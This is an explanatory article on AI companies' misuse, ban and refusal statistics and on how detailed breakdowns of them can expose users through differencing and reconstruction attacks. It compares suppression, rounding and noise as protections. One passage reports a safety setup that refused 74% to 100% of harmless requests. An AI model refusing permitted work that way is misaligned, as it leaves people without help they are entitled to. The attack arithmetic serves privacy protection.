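# Publishing AI misuse and refusal statistics without exposing users or attack methods

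## What do AI companies publish about misuse and refusals, and what does each number count?

AI developers publish how many accounts they banned for misuse, how many reports they sent to child-protection bodies and how many users they reported to the police. They less often publish refusal statistics, which cover requests that a model or a filter declined to answer. These figures appear in half-yearly transparency reports, in studies of particular threats and sometimes in one sentence of a blog post. Parents, researchers and regulators use them to judge whether a company's safeguards work. But a very small number can point to a particular person, and a detailed breakdown can show misusers which requests the company fails to notice. The size of these risks depends on what each number counts, which is often unclear from the labels.

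Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its series of statistics in February 2025 and announced five measures: banned accounts, appeals against bans, overturned bans, reports to the US child-protection centre, and government requests for data (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar page for child-safety reports and government requests, and has released its other figures one at a time in blog posts.

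### From a request to a statistic

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for help planning an attack on a neighbour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what should happen next. Other companies probably follow a similar process, though they may divide the steps differently.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence. The user can see a refusal, which happens when the model, or a filter in front of it, declines to answer. Refusals are most naturally counted by message, so one user who rewords a request twenty times and is refused each time produces as many refusals as twenty curious users who are each refused once. Deciding what counts as a refusal also takes some judgement, because OpenAI wants the model to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons while leaving out operational detail. For example,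 a reply that recounts a bombing but omits how the bomber built the device is partly an answer and partly a refusal.

Separately from the reply, monitoring software scans the chat. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, programs that sort chats into categories such as harmful and harmless, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When a tool finds something, it puts a silent flag on the chat or the account, a mark that the user isn't told about. Flags and refusals overlap only partly, because the model may refuse a request that no tool flags, or answer one that a tool flags afterwards. OpenAI adds that some risks show only as a pattern across one long conversation or several. In those cases, there may be no single message to count.

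Trained staff read the flagged chat in context and can dismiss it, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer investigation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI also announced penalties milder than a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. For attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI chose a warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The company can count each new penalty, but the penalties may also change existing counts. A user who stops after a 24-hour pause is not counted in the ban figures, though the same behaviour might have led to a ban a year earlier.

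A ban closes an account. OpenAI also tries to find and close the user's other accounts, so one persistent person can add several bans to the total. The user can appeal, and staff then recheck the decision.

Only a small number of cases reach the police. OpenAI refers a case when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This threshold is high, although the user need not have named a target, a method and a time. One case that fell below it began in June 2025, when OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user in British Columbia for possible furthering of violence and the company banned it. Eight months later, police allege, the same user killed eight people in a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not referred the user to police. The company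 had seen no evidence of an imminent threat, according to *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. A statistical table would count this case as one ban and no referral, the same as the case of a banned user who never intended violence.

| Step | What a company can count | Unit | On the two companies' transparency pages |
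|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declined requests | Message | Neither |
| Silent flag | Marks set by software | Message, chat or account | Neither |
| Human review | Cases read, by outcome | Case | Neither |
| Ban | Closed accounts | Account | Anthropic |
| Appeal | Appeals made, bans overturned | Appeal | Anthropic |
| Child-safety report | Reports sent, files reported | Report or file | Both |
| Police referral | Cases passed to police | Referral | Neither (OpenAI gave one figure in a blog post) |

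No line of the table counts people. The top three lines cover most of the activity but have no regularly published figure. Both companies file separate reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and Anthropic's covers content moderation for the chatbot features that fall under the law. Otherwise, refusals tend to become public through accounts of individual cases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), for instance, described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help discrediting the Japanese prime minister and did not get it. One such case proves that the model can refuse but doesn't show how often it does.

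### Anthropic's half-yearly figures

Anthropic counted 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals | Child-safety figure |
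|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 421 pieces of content |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 613 pieces of content |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 15,079 reports |

The increases in the ban column, first a doubling and then a much steeper rise, don't necessarily show growing misuse, because Anthropic changed its description of the bans it counts. The first two editions described bans for violations of its Usage Policy, which forbids things like weapons development and fraud. From January 2026 the description also covers violations of the consumer and commercial terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which sets the countries where people may use Claude. The count can now include someone who signed up from an unsupported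 country but used Claude only for harmless requests. It is unclear whether Anthropic already counted such bans under the older wording.

Anthropic used the same description for both periods, so the change of wording cannot explain the jump from 1.45 million to 11.4 million. The jump could have come from more users, better detection, a sweep against accounts registered in bulk, or a real surge in misuse. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell which of these caused it.

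Through 2025 Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that users appealed, and in the first half of 2026 it overturned 11%. The larger wave of bans may have caught more innocent users, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. The 11% covers only appealed bans, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were mistaken. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, or fewer if some appealed twice, and people who believe they did nothing wrong are presumably more likely to appeal than people with many throwaway accounts. Some of the appeals will also concern bans from the previous half-year.

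Anthropic's child-safety column changes its unit in the last row, from pieces of content to reports, so the apparent tripling from 5,005 to 15,079 compares two different things. The method of detection changed as well. Until mid-2025 Anthropic described only hash matching, which finds files that somebody has already identified as abuse material. By January 2026 it had added classifiers, which can find new files. One might guess that the classifiers account for most of the growth, but the breakdown for 2026 points the other way: 12,614 reports came from hash matching, 2,018 from the classifier for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. (These add up to 14,825. Anthropic gives no category for the other 254.)

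### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's largest regularly published numbers concern child safety. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content. The reports go to the CyberTipline, a central collection point run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. NCMEC reviews them and passes them to police forces. Chats can therefore reach the police this way as well as through direct referrals for violence, which are far fewer.

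OpenAI warns in the notes to its report for the first half of 2025 that the nearly equal numbers of reports and pieces of content do not mean one file per report or one offender per file. A single report can contain several files, and the same file can appear in several reports if it turns up in different accounts. The same user can also be the subject of several reports, and OpenAI sends supplementary reports on the worst cases, which also count toward the total. The 126,597 reports could therefore involve far fewer users, but OpenAI does not publish the number of users.

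Government requests for data are counted separately, since here the authorities approach the company rather than the reverse. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for information other than the content of chats. It disclosed data in response to 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. The number of such requests rose to 620 in the first half of 2026.

In October 2025 OpenAI published a different kind of statistic, a set of rates. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two percentages therefore use different definitions as well as different denominators. The share of users who have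 such a conversation at some point in a year would be higher than the weekly share. OpenAI gave parallel estimates for possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of users) and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%). It noted that the categories overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once.

These figures don't measure misuse, but they are relevant here because the same methods produce misuse figures, and OpenAI was unusually open about the weaknesses of those methods. It called the figures its best current estimates and expected them to change materially as its definitions and methods improved. It also published test scores, such as 91% compliance with its guidelines on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version of the model. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them,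 so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

The police referral figure comes with the least detail of all. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI did not give the countries, the agencies, the kinds of threat, any arrests, the total for an earlier quarter, or the number of users or chats behind the figure. As evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a man in Brazil whom police accused of planning to kill his young son. The Brazilian courts released the man on 13 August after 54 days in custody. If those dates are right, he was detained around 20 June, before the third quarter started, and the referral that led to his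 arrest is not among the 200.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers to the community, and it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data to support these findings". OpenAI has not said which data, and it has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country, banned accounts or chats that ChatGPT ended automatically, or the error rate of the system that estimates whether a user is under 18.

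### Why a count is not a rate of misuse

A little arithmetic shows how loosely the number of flags can follow the amount of misuse. Three terms describe how good a classifier is. Recall is the share of real cases that it catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of harmless chats that it flags by mistake. If *N* is the number of chats, *p* the share that are really harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

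flags = *N* × (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Only *p* is the rate of misuse. If one in 10,000 of a million chats is harmful, even a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 90 of the 100 harmful chats and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 8%. If misuse then doubles, flags rise from roughly 1,090 to 1,180, an 8% increase that a busy reader would put down to chance. If misuse stays the same and engineers halve the false positive rate, flags drop by almost half.

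OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, using the example of a medical test for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. In November 2026 it also gave a real example close to the invented one. It estimated that its new classifier for abuse images would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. A published count of flags would have fallen by about half in the month of the switch, even if users had behaved the same.

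Firms that tried the new classifier early reported different measures, so their results are not comparable. At one firm, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material (precision). Another found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations (recall). A third said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the firm's rules for banning people as much as on the classifier.

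Counts taken later in the process have the same problem and also depend on human decisions. OpenAI's child-safety reports are the best-known example. The company sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a rise of almost 80 times. The number of pieces of content in those reports rose from 3,252 to 74,559, or about 23 times. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives both pairs of numbers. A report covered between three and four pieces of content on average in 2024 and about one in 2025, so a good part of the 80-fold rise came from putting less content in each report. Growth in users, wider use of image uploads and more thorough detection may all have contributed to the 23-fold rise in content, alongside any growth in abuse, but the published totals do not separate them.

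A change in the law can have the same effect. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the REPORT Act, a US law that widened the duty to report, and says the new total more realistically reflects how many children traffickers exploit online.

NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link between generative AI and child sexual exploitation, but that total is a poor guide to how many people use AI to abuse children. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the reports, and these contained nothing an investigator could follow up. Among the rest, more than 145,000 concerned users who altered abuse files with AI tools, more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate abuse material from uploaded images and text prompts, and over 7,000 concerned users who had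 generated or possessed AI-made material. Another 133,000 lacked enough detail for NCMEC to tell what role AI had played. More than 12,000 were about abuse material that developers had found in their models' training data, which need not have involved any action by a chatbot user.

Refusal counts are also hard to interpret because refusals come from two sources. Many companies put a filter in front of the model, and the model can also refuse on its own. Published results usually give the total and credit it to the filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) separated the two. It kept the filter, the models and the test requests the same and varied only what information reached the filter. The filter's share of the refusals was 0% in one setting, 41% to 45% in another and 99% in the last, although an ordinary results table would describe all three the same way. The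 99% came from a test design that gave the filter information no working filter would have. In a separate comparison, two systems with filters refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, but the filter made 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second, where the model made all 91.

As Zhang and colleagues note, this does not mean that the second system was unsafe. But the same filter may not produce the same result when someone installs it in front of a weaker model. A high refusal count can also be a bad sign. On one family of models, the setup with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests. The company that runs a system can separate the filter's refusals from the model's without extra work, because a blocked request gets a fixed message in place of the model's reply. Readers would need that split, and a matching figure for harmless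 requests, to interpret a refusal statistic.

Some published numbers cover only a selected sample. In June 2026 Anthropic released a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared what the account holders did with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls the 832 a subset of the bans in that period, and Anthropic explains in the full report that it chose accounts for which it had enough detail to map the techniques. That is a sensible way to study methods, but the number can't be used to estimate how common AI-assisted hacking is. Percentages within the sample also exclude attackers who left too little detail to map, and who may well be more careful.

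### Who can be harmed, and who gains

The people most directly at risk from publication are the users counted in the figures, including those a classifier flagged by mistake and those who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and expected nobody else to know. A count of two in a small country might put them at risk, unlike a national total in the millions.

Disclosures can also expose people who never used the product. In the Brazilian case that OpenAI cited, the man's son is a child who only appeared in his father's chats. Press coverage gave the boy's age and the father's age, occupation and state, which is probably enough for anyone in the district to recognise them both. The father denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that investigators received his questions without ChatGPT's replies. CyberTipline reports can contain information about the child in the images as well as about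 the offender, and a detailed account of a cyberattack may identify the hacked organisation, possibly before it has repaired the damage.

A wider group gains. Parents want to know whether the protections for teenagers are effective. When OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* welcomed the promises and asked for evidence that they work. Regulators need figures to enforce reporting duties, and wrongly banned users benefit if a rising share of overturned bans embarrasses a company into checking its decisions. Child-protection workers could use NCMEC's breakdown to argue for reports that they can act on. The companies gain as well. OpenAI chose the quarter and unit for its police figure and the two news stories that accompanied it, and it will decide which data go into the 2027 report.

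## How can a table of totals point to one person?

A company that breaks its bans down by country and type of misuse will end up with some very small numbers. Suppose a company bans 74 accounts for weapons-related use between July and September in four small countries: 46 in P, 17 in Q, 9 in R and 2 in S. It worries that people in S could guess who owned those 2 accounts, so it leaves that number out of the table, which statisticians call suppression.

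| Country | True figures | S withheld | R and S withheld | Corrected edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Q | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| R | 9 | 9 | withheld | withheld |
| S | 2 | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 74 | 75 |

### How subtraction brings a withheld number back

Withholding only S's count doesn't hide it, because a reader can subtract the other three countries' counts from the total (74 − 46 − 17 − 9) and get 2. Using published figures to work out one that the publisher left out is called differencing.

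The company could withhold R as well, so that the reader can work out only that R + S = 11. But suppose the notes to the table explain that the company hides every count from 1 to 4, plus one larger count where necessary to prevent subtraction. R and S can't both be 4 or less, since they add up to 11, so one is between 1 and 4 and the other is between 7 and 10. If S is by far the smaller country, the reader will conclude that its count is between 1 and 4, which means the company banned at least one account there.

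Now suppose the company issues a corrected edition because it had missed an account that it closed in the last week of September. The total goes up to 75 while P and Q stay the same, so the missing account must have been in R or S. If a newspaper in S reported that week that police had arrested a local man for building a bomb, and named him, many readers would assume the account was his. They could be wrong, because it might belong to someone in R or to someone else in S. Even if the newspaper never mentioned a chatbot, readers could connect him to one by comparing two editions of a table in which the company had hidden every small number.

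Totals of 20,417 and 20,418 reveal one additional ban as clearly as 74 and 75 do, so checking only the size of each published cell won't prevent this disclosure.

The figures can also come from different publications. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a salary example in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report gives the number of engineers as six and the total pay of a team of five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, though neither document gives an individual salary. If the report stays internal, only people with access to it can do the subtraction. A company that publishes ban figures has less control, because police forces, courts and newspapers publish their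 own numbers about some of the same people.

### What a reader can learn about the people in the table

A reader who has recovered the 2 still needs to find out whose accounts they were. This takes re-identification, which means linking published data without names to a particular person. What the reader gains from it varies.

Sometimes a table reveals only that somebody is in the data. That doesn't matter in a census, which is supposed to include everyone, but in other datasets it is the sensitive fact. The EDPB gives the mild example of a rowing club dataset, where working out that Alex is in the data also tells you that Alex is a member. Being in a table of weapons-related bans is much more damaging, because the company suspected everyone in it of misuse. Someone who learns that a neighbour is one of the 2 in S could start treating the neighbour differently without knowing anything else.

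A reader who already knows that a person is in the table may learn a new sensitive fact about them from it. Say a student in S told friends that he lost his account over an unpaid bill, but they have found out that he is one of the 2. If the company splits the figure into 2 bans for explosives and 0 for firearms, the friends also learn that his ban was for explosives, because the firearms count is zero. The EDPB describes a similar leak in an anonymous staff survey, where the manager sees only how many people chose each score. If the whole team took part and nobody gave more than 3 out of 5, the manager knows that everyone on the team is critical.

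Readers can also learn something about a small group without knowing which member it applies to. If the company reported that both accounts in S belonged to students, and S has one college with thirty students, all thirty would come under suspicion, even though at least twenty-eight of them had nothing to do with the accounts.

The accounts in the table can also belong to people who did nothing wrong. A novelist researching a bombing or a chemistry teacher preparing a lesson could be banned by mistake, and the ban stays in the figures at least until an appeal succeeds. If the company then removes it from the next edition, the total falls by one, but only readers who compare the editions will notice, and copies of the old edition will still exist. A column headed "bans for weapons-related use" also looks much more like a list of would-be attackers than one headed "accounts our staff judged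 to have broken the weapons rules", though the number would be the same.

Because companies count accounts rather than people, the 2 in S could be one person with two accounts. Banned users can also learn more from the table than other readers can, because they know about their own bans. In S, a person with one banned account can subtract it and learn that the company banned exactly one other. If that person was planning something with a friend, they have reason to suspect that the other account was the friend's.

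### What a news report adds

The Brazilian case that OpenAI cited in October 2026 shows how much outside information a real news report can supply. Police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested a farmer on 19 June, after OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Eight days later the newspaper Correio Braziliense (2026) printed his age, his son's age, the rural locality where police arrested him and the motive they suspected.

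The BBC was more careful, but its reporting was still quite detailed. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), a BBC report carried by a Brazilian newspaper, gave the man an invented name but kept the state and both ages. A later BBC report, republished by the Ukrainian site InternetUA as *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), said the BBC was withholding his name to protect his son. Withholding it does little to protect the boy once another newspaper has printed the locality. The BBC's journalists also read the man's messages to ChatGPT and quoted some of them.

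In the same report, the head of the state's cybercrime police said this was the first case in Espírito Santo to begin with an alert from an AI system, and only the third in Brazil. So if OpenAI published its police referrals by country and quarter, the number for Brazil would probably be tiny. Suppose it was 1 for April to June. Anyone who had read the news could tell who that was, but they would learn little from it, since the press had already reported the referral. The harm would come if OpenAI also listed the kind of threat, earlier warnings on the account or signs of suicidal thoughts, because each entry would be a fact about this man.

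A 2 in the cell might do more harm than a 1, because it would show that OpenAI had referred a second person whom the press had not yet found, and give reporters a reason to look. The police officer's "third in Brazil" could help them, because it covers alerts from all AI companies and they could subtract OpenAI's share. Reporters can't do this with the figure OpenAI did publish, which was over 200 referrals with no breakdown by country.

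By September the police had not charged the farmer. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the police could investigate anybody if an AI's reading of someone's words were enough to open an investigation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents reported in the news. The AI-generated summary in its *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) says the arrest led to the "prevention of potential harm". Someone who matched a row in a referral table to this case could easily find that summary first.

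European law gives little weight to the argument that nobody will take the trouble to combine all these sources. When the EU's highest court had to decide whether a press release contained personal data, it judged the question from the position of investigative journalists, because press releases are meant for them. They are better at finding people than the average reader, and transparency reports have much the same audience. The EDPB, which cites the case, also warns against relying on a lack of motivation, and expects AI agents to make it easier to gather and combine scattered public information.

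### When many figures describe the same people

Differencing uses a few figures at a time. With enough figures about the same people, a computer can recover the secrets of nearly all of them at once. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved this for a very simple database. It contains one secret for each of *n* people, written as 1 or 0, for instance 1 if the company banned the person and 0 if it didn't. Call these secrets *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ. A question picks out a group *q* and asks how many people in it have a 1:

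true answer(*q*) = sum of *b*ᵢ over everyone *i* in *q*

Suppose a company gives exact ban counts for four overlapping groups: one ban among Ana and Ben, one among Ben and Cleo, one among Cleo and Dan, and two among Ana, Ben and Cleo. No single count reveals whether a particular person was banned. But the three-person group has one more ban than Ana and Ben alone, so Cleo was banned. Ben and Dan were not, because each is in a pair with Cleo that has only one ban. Since Ben was not banned, Ana was.

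This still works when the answers are slightly wrong, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose there are twenty people and each answer can be off by up to 1 in either direction, which is 5% of twenty. The attacker asks how many people are banned in every possible group, a little over a million questions, then looks for any list of banned people that fits all the answers to within 1. Such a list can be wrong about at most four people. If it were wrong about five, at least three of the mistakes would go the same way, such as three banned people missing from the list. The attacker has asked about exactly those three. The true answer was 3, so the published answer was at least 2, but the list implies 0, so the attacker would have rejected it. The same reasoning applies to three people wrongly included on the list.

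If every answer about a group of *n* people is within α*n* of the truth, the attacker gets the secrets of all but at most 4α*n* people right. With errors of up to 5% of *n*, that is at least 80% of the secrets. However, the attacker needs to ask 2ⁿ questions, which for a hundred people is a 31-digit number.

Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version of the attack, which needs more accurate answers but only a number of random questions proportional to *n*. The errors have to be well below √*n*, and the number of people the attacker gets wrong is then at most proportional to the square of the error. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100. If the answers are off by 10, the attacker gets roughly 100 people wrong and the other 9,900 right. (The proof leaves a constant factor open, so these are rough sizes.) If the answers are off by 100, the guarantee disappears, because 100 squared is 10,000, which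 is everyone. What counts as "sufficiently accurate" therefore depends on how many questions the attacker can ask. Errors of 5% are small enough for someone who can ask about every group, while someone with roughly *n* questions needs errors well below √*n*.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains where √*n* comes from. If a company answered all the questions using a random half of its users and doubled the results, the errors would be roughly that size. Nobody could rebuild the missing half from such answers, but the half in the sample would have no protection, so blocking this attack doesn't guarantee that people's data stays private. Adding large errors to only a few cells doesn't help much, because the practical attack still works if three quarters of the answers are accurate.

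How far this applies to ban figures depends on how many breakdowns a company publishes. Five numbers are far too few to rebuild a list of 75 accounts. A table by country counts each account only once, and Cohen and colleagues note that such simple tallies can be protected by adding much smaller errors. The risk grows when the company adds tables by month, age group, type of misuse, method of detection and combinations of these, because every cell adds information about the same people.

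The basic attack also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the people except the secret. The public rarely knows that much about a chatbot's users. An employer or a university that buys accounts for its members might, and it could use the attack to learn whether a member is in the ban table at all. These attacks have also worked in practice. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reports that some of its authors rebuilt data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. The US Census Bureau did something similar to its own 2010 figures.

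### Is a recovered number a harm in itself?

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), published in August with data from a pilot for outside researchers, includes a threat model, which describes the attacks and harms the company wants to prevent. Anthropic withholds any group of conversations with too few users, but accepts that readers can sometimes work out what is missing. In its example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it helps someone connect an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about such a person, attribute something to a small identifiable group, or expose an organisation's confidential activity.

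There is a good case for this. One frustrated conversation somewhere among Claude's users doesn't identify anyone. To prevent the subtraction, Anthropic would also have to hide the 29% or blur both figures, and researchers would lose real information. Withholding a small group also removes its written description, which is probably more revealing than the number. The EDPB's draft, which Anthropic uses as a standard, partly supports the distinction. Under the draft, a conclusion drawn from the data counts as a failure only if it concerns a single identifiable person and could affect that person's rights or interests, and even a failure on one criterion doesn't automatically make the data personal.

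Anthropic also guards against differencing by using a separate random sample and time period for each study, so an attacker gains little by comparing one study with another. Anthropic says it would reconsider if it ever ran several studies on the same sample.

A publisher can't know on the day of release what a recovered number will lead to. A newspaper report that links that number to a named person may appear a month later, when nobody remembers the table. The EDPB asks publishers to examine even conclusions that look harmless at first, because they may help with a further step towards identifying someone. Anthropic's threat model assumes that attackers can use news archives, social media and public records, and that narrowing the possibilities to a small set of real people may count as a successful attack. How small the set must be depends on the subject. In Anthropic's example, twenty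 people who like swimming are much less of a concern than twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship.

By that standard, twenty people suspected of planning an attack would be worse than either. Anthropic wrote the threat model for research on ordinary use, where its choice seems reasonable, but it suggests that the same principles could apply to other AI companies' usage data. Ban tables lack most of the features that make the choice safe. They count every ban instead of a sample, a corrected edition covers the same accounts as the original, and the column heading already states the accusation, so a reader only has to find the name. To apply Anthropic's rule to these tables, a company would have to check, before each edition, what a local journalist could link to every number a reader can work out, including the ones it withheld.

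## How much protection do thresholds, rounding and added noise give?

Health agencies and statistical offices have long published small, sensitive counts, such as deaths in a rural county or patients with a rare diagnosis. They apply a fixed rule to every table, usually without trying to guess what a journalist might do with each number. An AI company could adopt any of these rules.

The table below shows how the main protections would change the figures for weapons-related bans, where the true counts are 46 for P, 17 for Q, 9 for R and 2 for S. The last column covers the corrected edition, in which the company adds one missed account, raising the true total from 74 to 75.

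| Method | P | Q | R | S | Total | What S could be | Does the correction show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold counts from 1 to 10 | 46 | 17 | withheld | withheld | 74 | 1 to 10 | Yes |
| Withhold 1 to 7, round the rest to the nearest 5 | 45 | 15 | 10 | withheld | 75 | 1 to 7 | No |
| Round at random to a multiple of 3 (one possible result) | 45 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 75 | 1 to 5 | Probably not |
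| Give ranges | over 36 | 17 | under 11 | under 11 | 74 | 1 to 10 | Yes |
| Merge R and S | 46 | 17 | 11 with S | 11 with R | 74 | 0 to 11 | Yes |
| Add random noise (one possible result) | 47 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 76 | Probably 0 to 6 | Not reliably |

### Minimum cell sizes

A minimum cell size is the smallest count a publisher will print. Researchers using data from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, may not publish any count from 1 to 10, or any other figure that would let a reader work one out. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* explains the rule with worked examples.

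Other agencies set slightly different thresholds. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forbids users of its birth and death records to publish figures that represent nine or fewer births or deaths (*Data Use Restrictions*), and it withholds counts of 1 to 9 deaths in its own database (*Provisional Mortality Statistics*). The Arkansas Department of Health's *ADH Small Numbers Standards* (2025) require staff to withhold non-zero counts below ten, with a few exceptions. NHS Digital's *Disclosure control methodology for Hospital Episode Statistics and Emergency Care Data Set* requires analysts of English hospital data to withhold counts of 1 to 7 in subnational figures. Stats NZ's *Methodological standard for confidentiality in the 2023 Census* (2024) requires counts below six to be withheld in tables that New Zealand's statistics office classes as sensitive. These thresholds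 look more like conventions than calculated values, since the CDC allows a count of ten deaths to be published, while a count of ten Medicare patients must be withheld.

Under the Medicare rule, the company withholds the counts for both R and S, and the reader can work out only that they add up to 11. Each could be anything from 1 to 10. This protects S better than the threshold of 4 in the earlier example, which let a reader narrow its count to between 1 and 4. But the reader still learns that S had at least one ban, because the rule allows zeros and the company would have published a zero if S had none.

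Stats NZ avoids this leak by also withholding zeros in its tables on sensitive subjects, such as sexual identity, so a blank cell might mean that nobody was there. Weapons-related bans seem to call for the same treatment, because being in the table at all is damaging. English figures on hospital tooth extractions also hide zeros, but for a different reason. According to *Data quality and disclosure control for hospital-based tooth extraction data*, some extractions never reach the hospital's records, so a zero may be false. A zero in a ban table may also be false, since the company can only count the accounts it caught.

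Besides applying its threshold, the CDC requires people who use its data to agree not to try to identify anyone. An AI company that publishes a report on the open web has no such agreement with its readers, so copying the CDC's threshold gives it only part of the CDC's protection.

If only one cell falls below the threshold, the publisher has to hide a second one so that readers can't work out the first by subtracting from the total. Tables with two dimensions need more hidden cells. CalHHS's *4.4 Statistical Masking*, from California's health agency, advises hiding at least two cells in every row and column that contains a hidden one. Suppose the company splits its bans into explosives and firearms, and wants to hide the 2 explosives bans in S. It also has to hide S's firearms count and both counts for another country.

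CalHHS suggests suppressing the extra cells that are smallest, least interesting to analysts, or most similar to the cell that needs protection. Somebody has to make that choice for every table and check it against the other tables. NHS Digital stopped doing this for its hospital data in 2018 because the manual checks took considerable time, risked errors and could produce inconsistent tables.

Hiding cells doesn't conceal the correction, because the printed total still goes from 74 to 75. ResDAC describes a similar case in which researchers narrow a study to 2,000 patients, then apply one last condition that leaves 1,993. Both numbers are large, but the 7 excluded patients break the Medicare rule. By the same reasoning, a company that prints 74 and then 75 has published a count of 1. If it followed the rule strictly, it would have to leave the error uncorrected or correct it only as part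 of a larger revision.

### Rounding, ranges and merged categories

NHS Digital's replacement method hides counts from 1 to 7 and rounds everything else, including the total, to the nearest 5. Subtracting the published counts from the total now gives 75 − 45 − 15 − 10 = 5, which is wrong. Each rounded figure can be off by up to 2, and with these errors combined, the hidden count S could still be any number from 1 to 7.

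Rounding also hides the correction. The true total goes from 74 to 75, but the printed total stays at 75. If the missing account was in R, the true count goes from 9 to 10, and the table shows 10 both times. This is partly luck, because adding one account changes the rounded figure for one starting number in five. If the true total had been 77, the printed figure would have moved from 75 to 80, and a reader who knew that the company had added exactly one account could have worked out both true totals. The company would also lose this protection if it left its grand total unrounded, like the total for England in the tooth extraction figures.

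Rounding does the most harm when readers compare rates. In NHS Digital's examples, 8 out of 27 is 30% and 12 out of 23 is 52%, but after rounding both become 10 out of 25, or 40%. NHS Digital's analysts therefore publish a percentage only if the rounded denominator is at least 400. The ban counts for all four countries in the ban table are far below that, so the company couldn't usefully publish the share of bans it overturned in each country.

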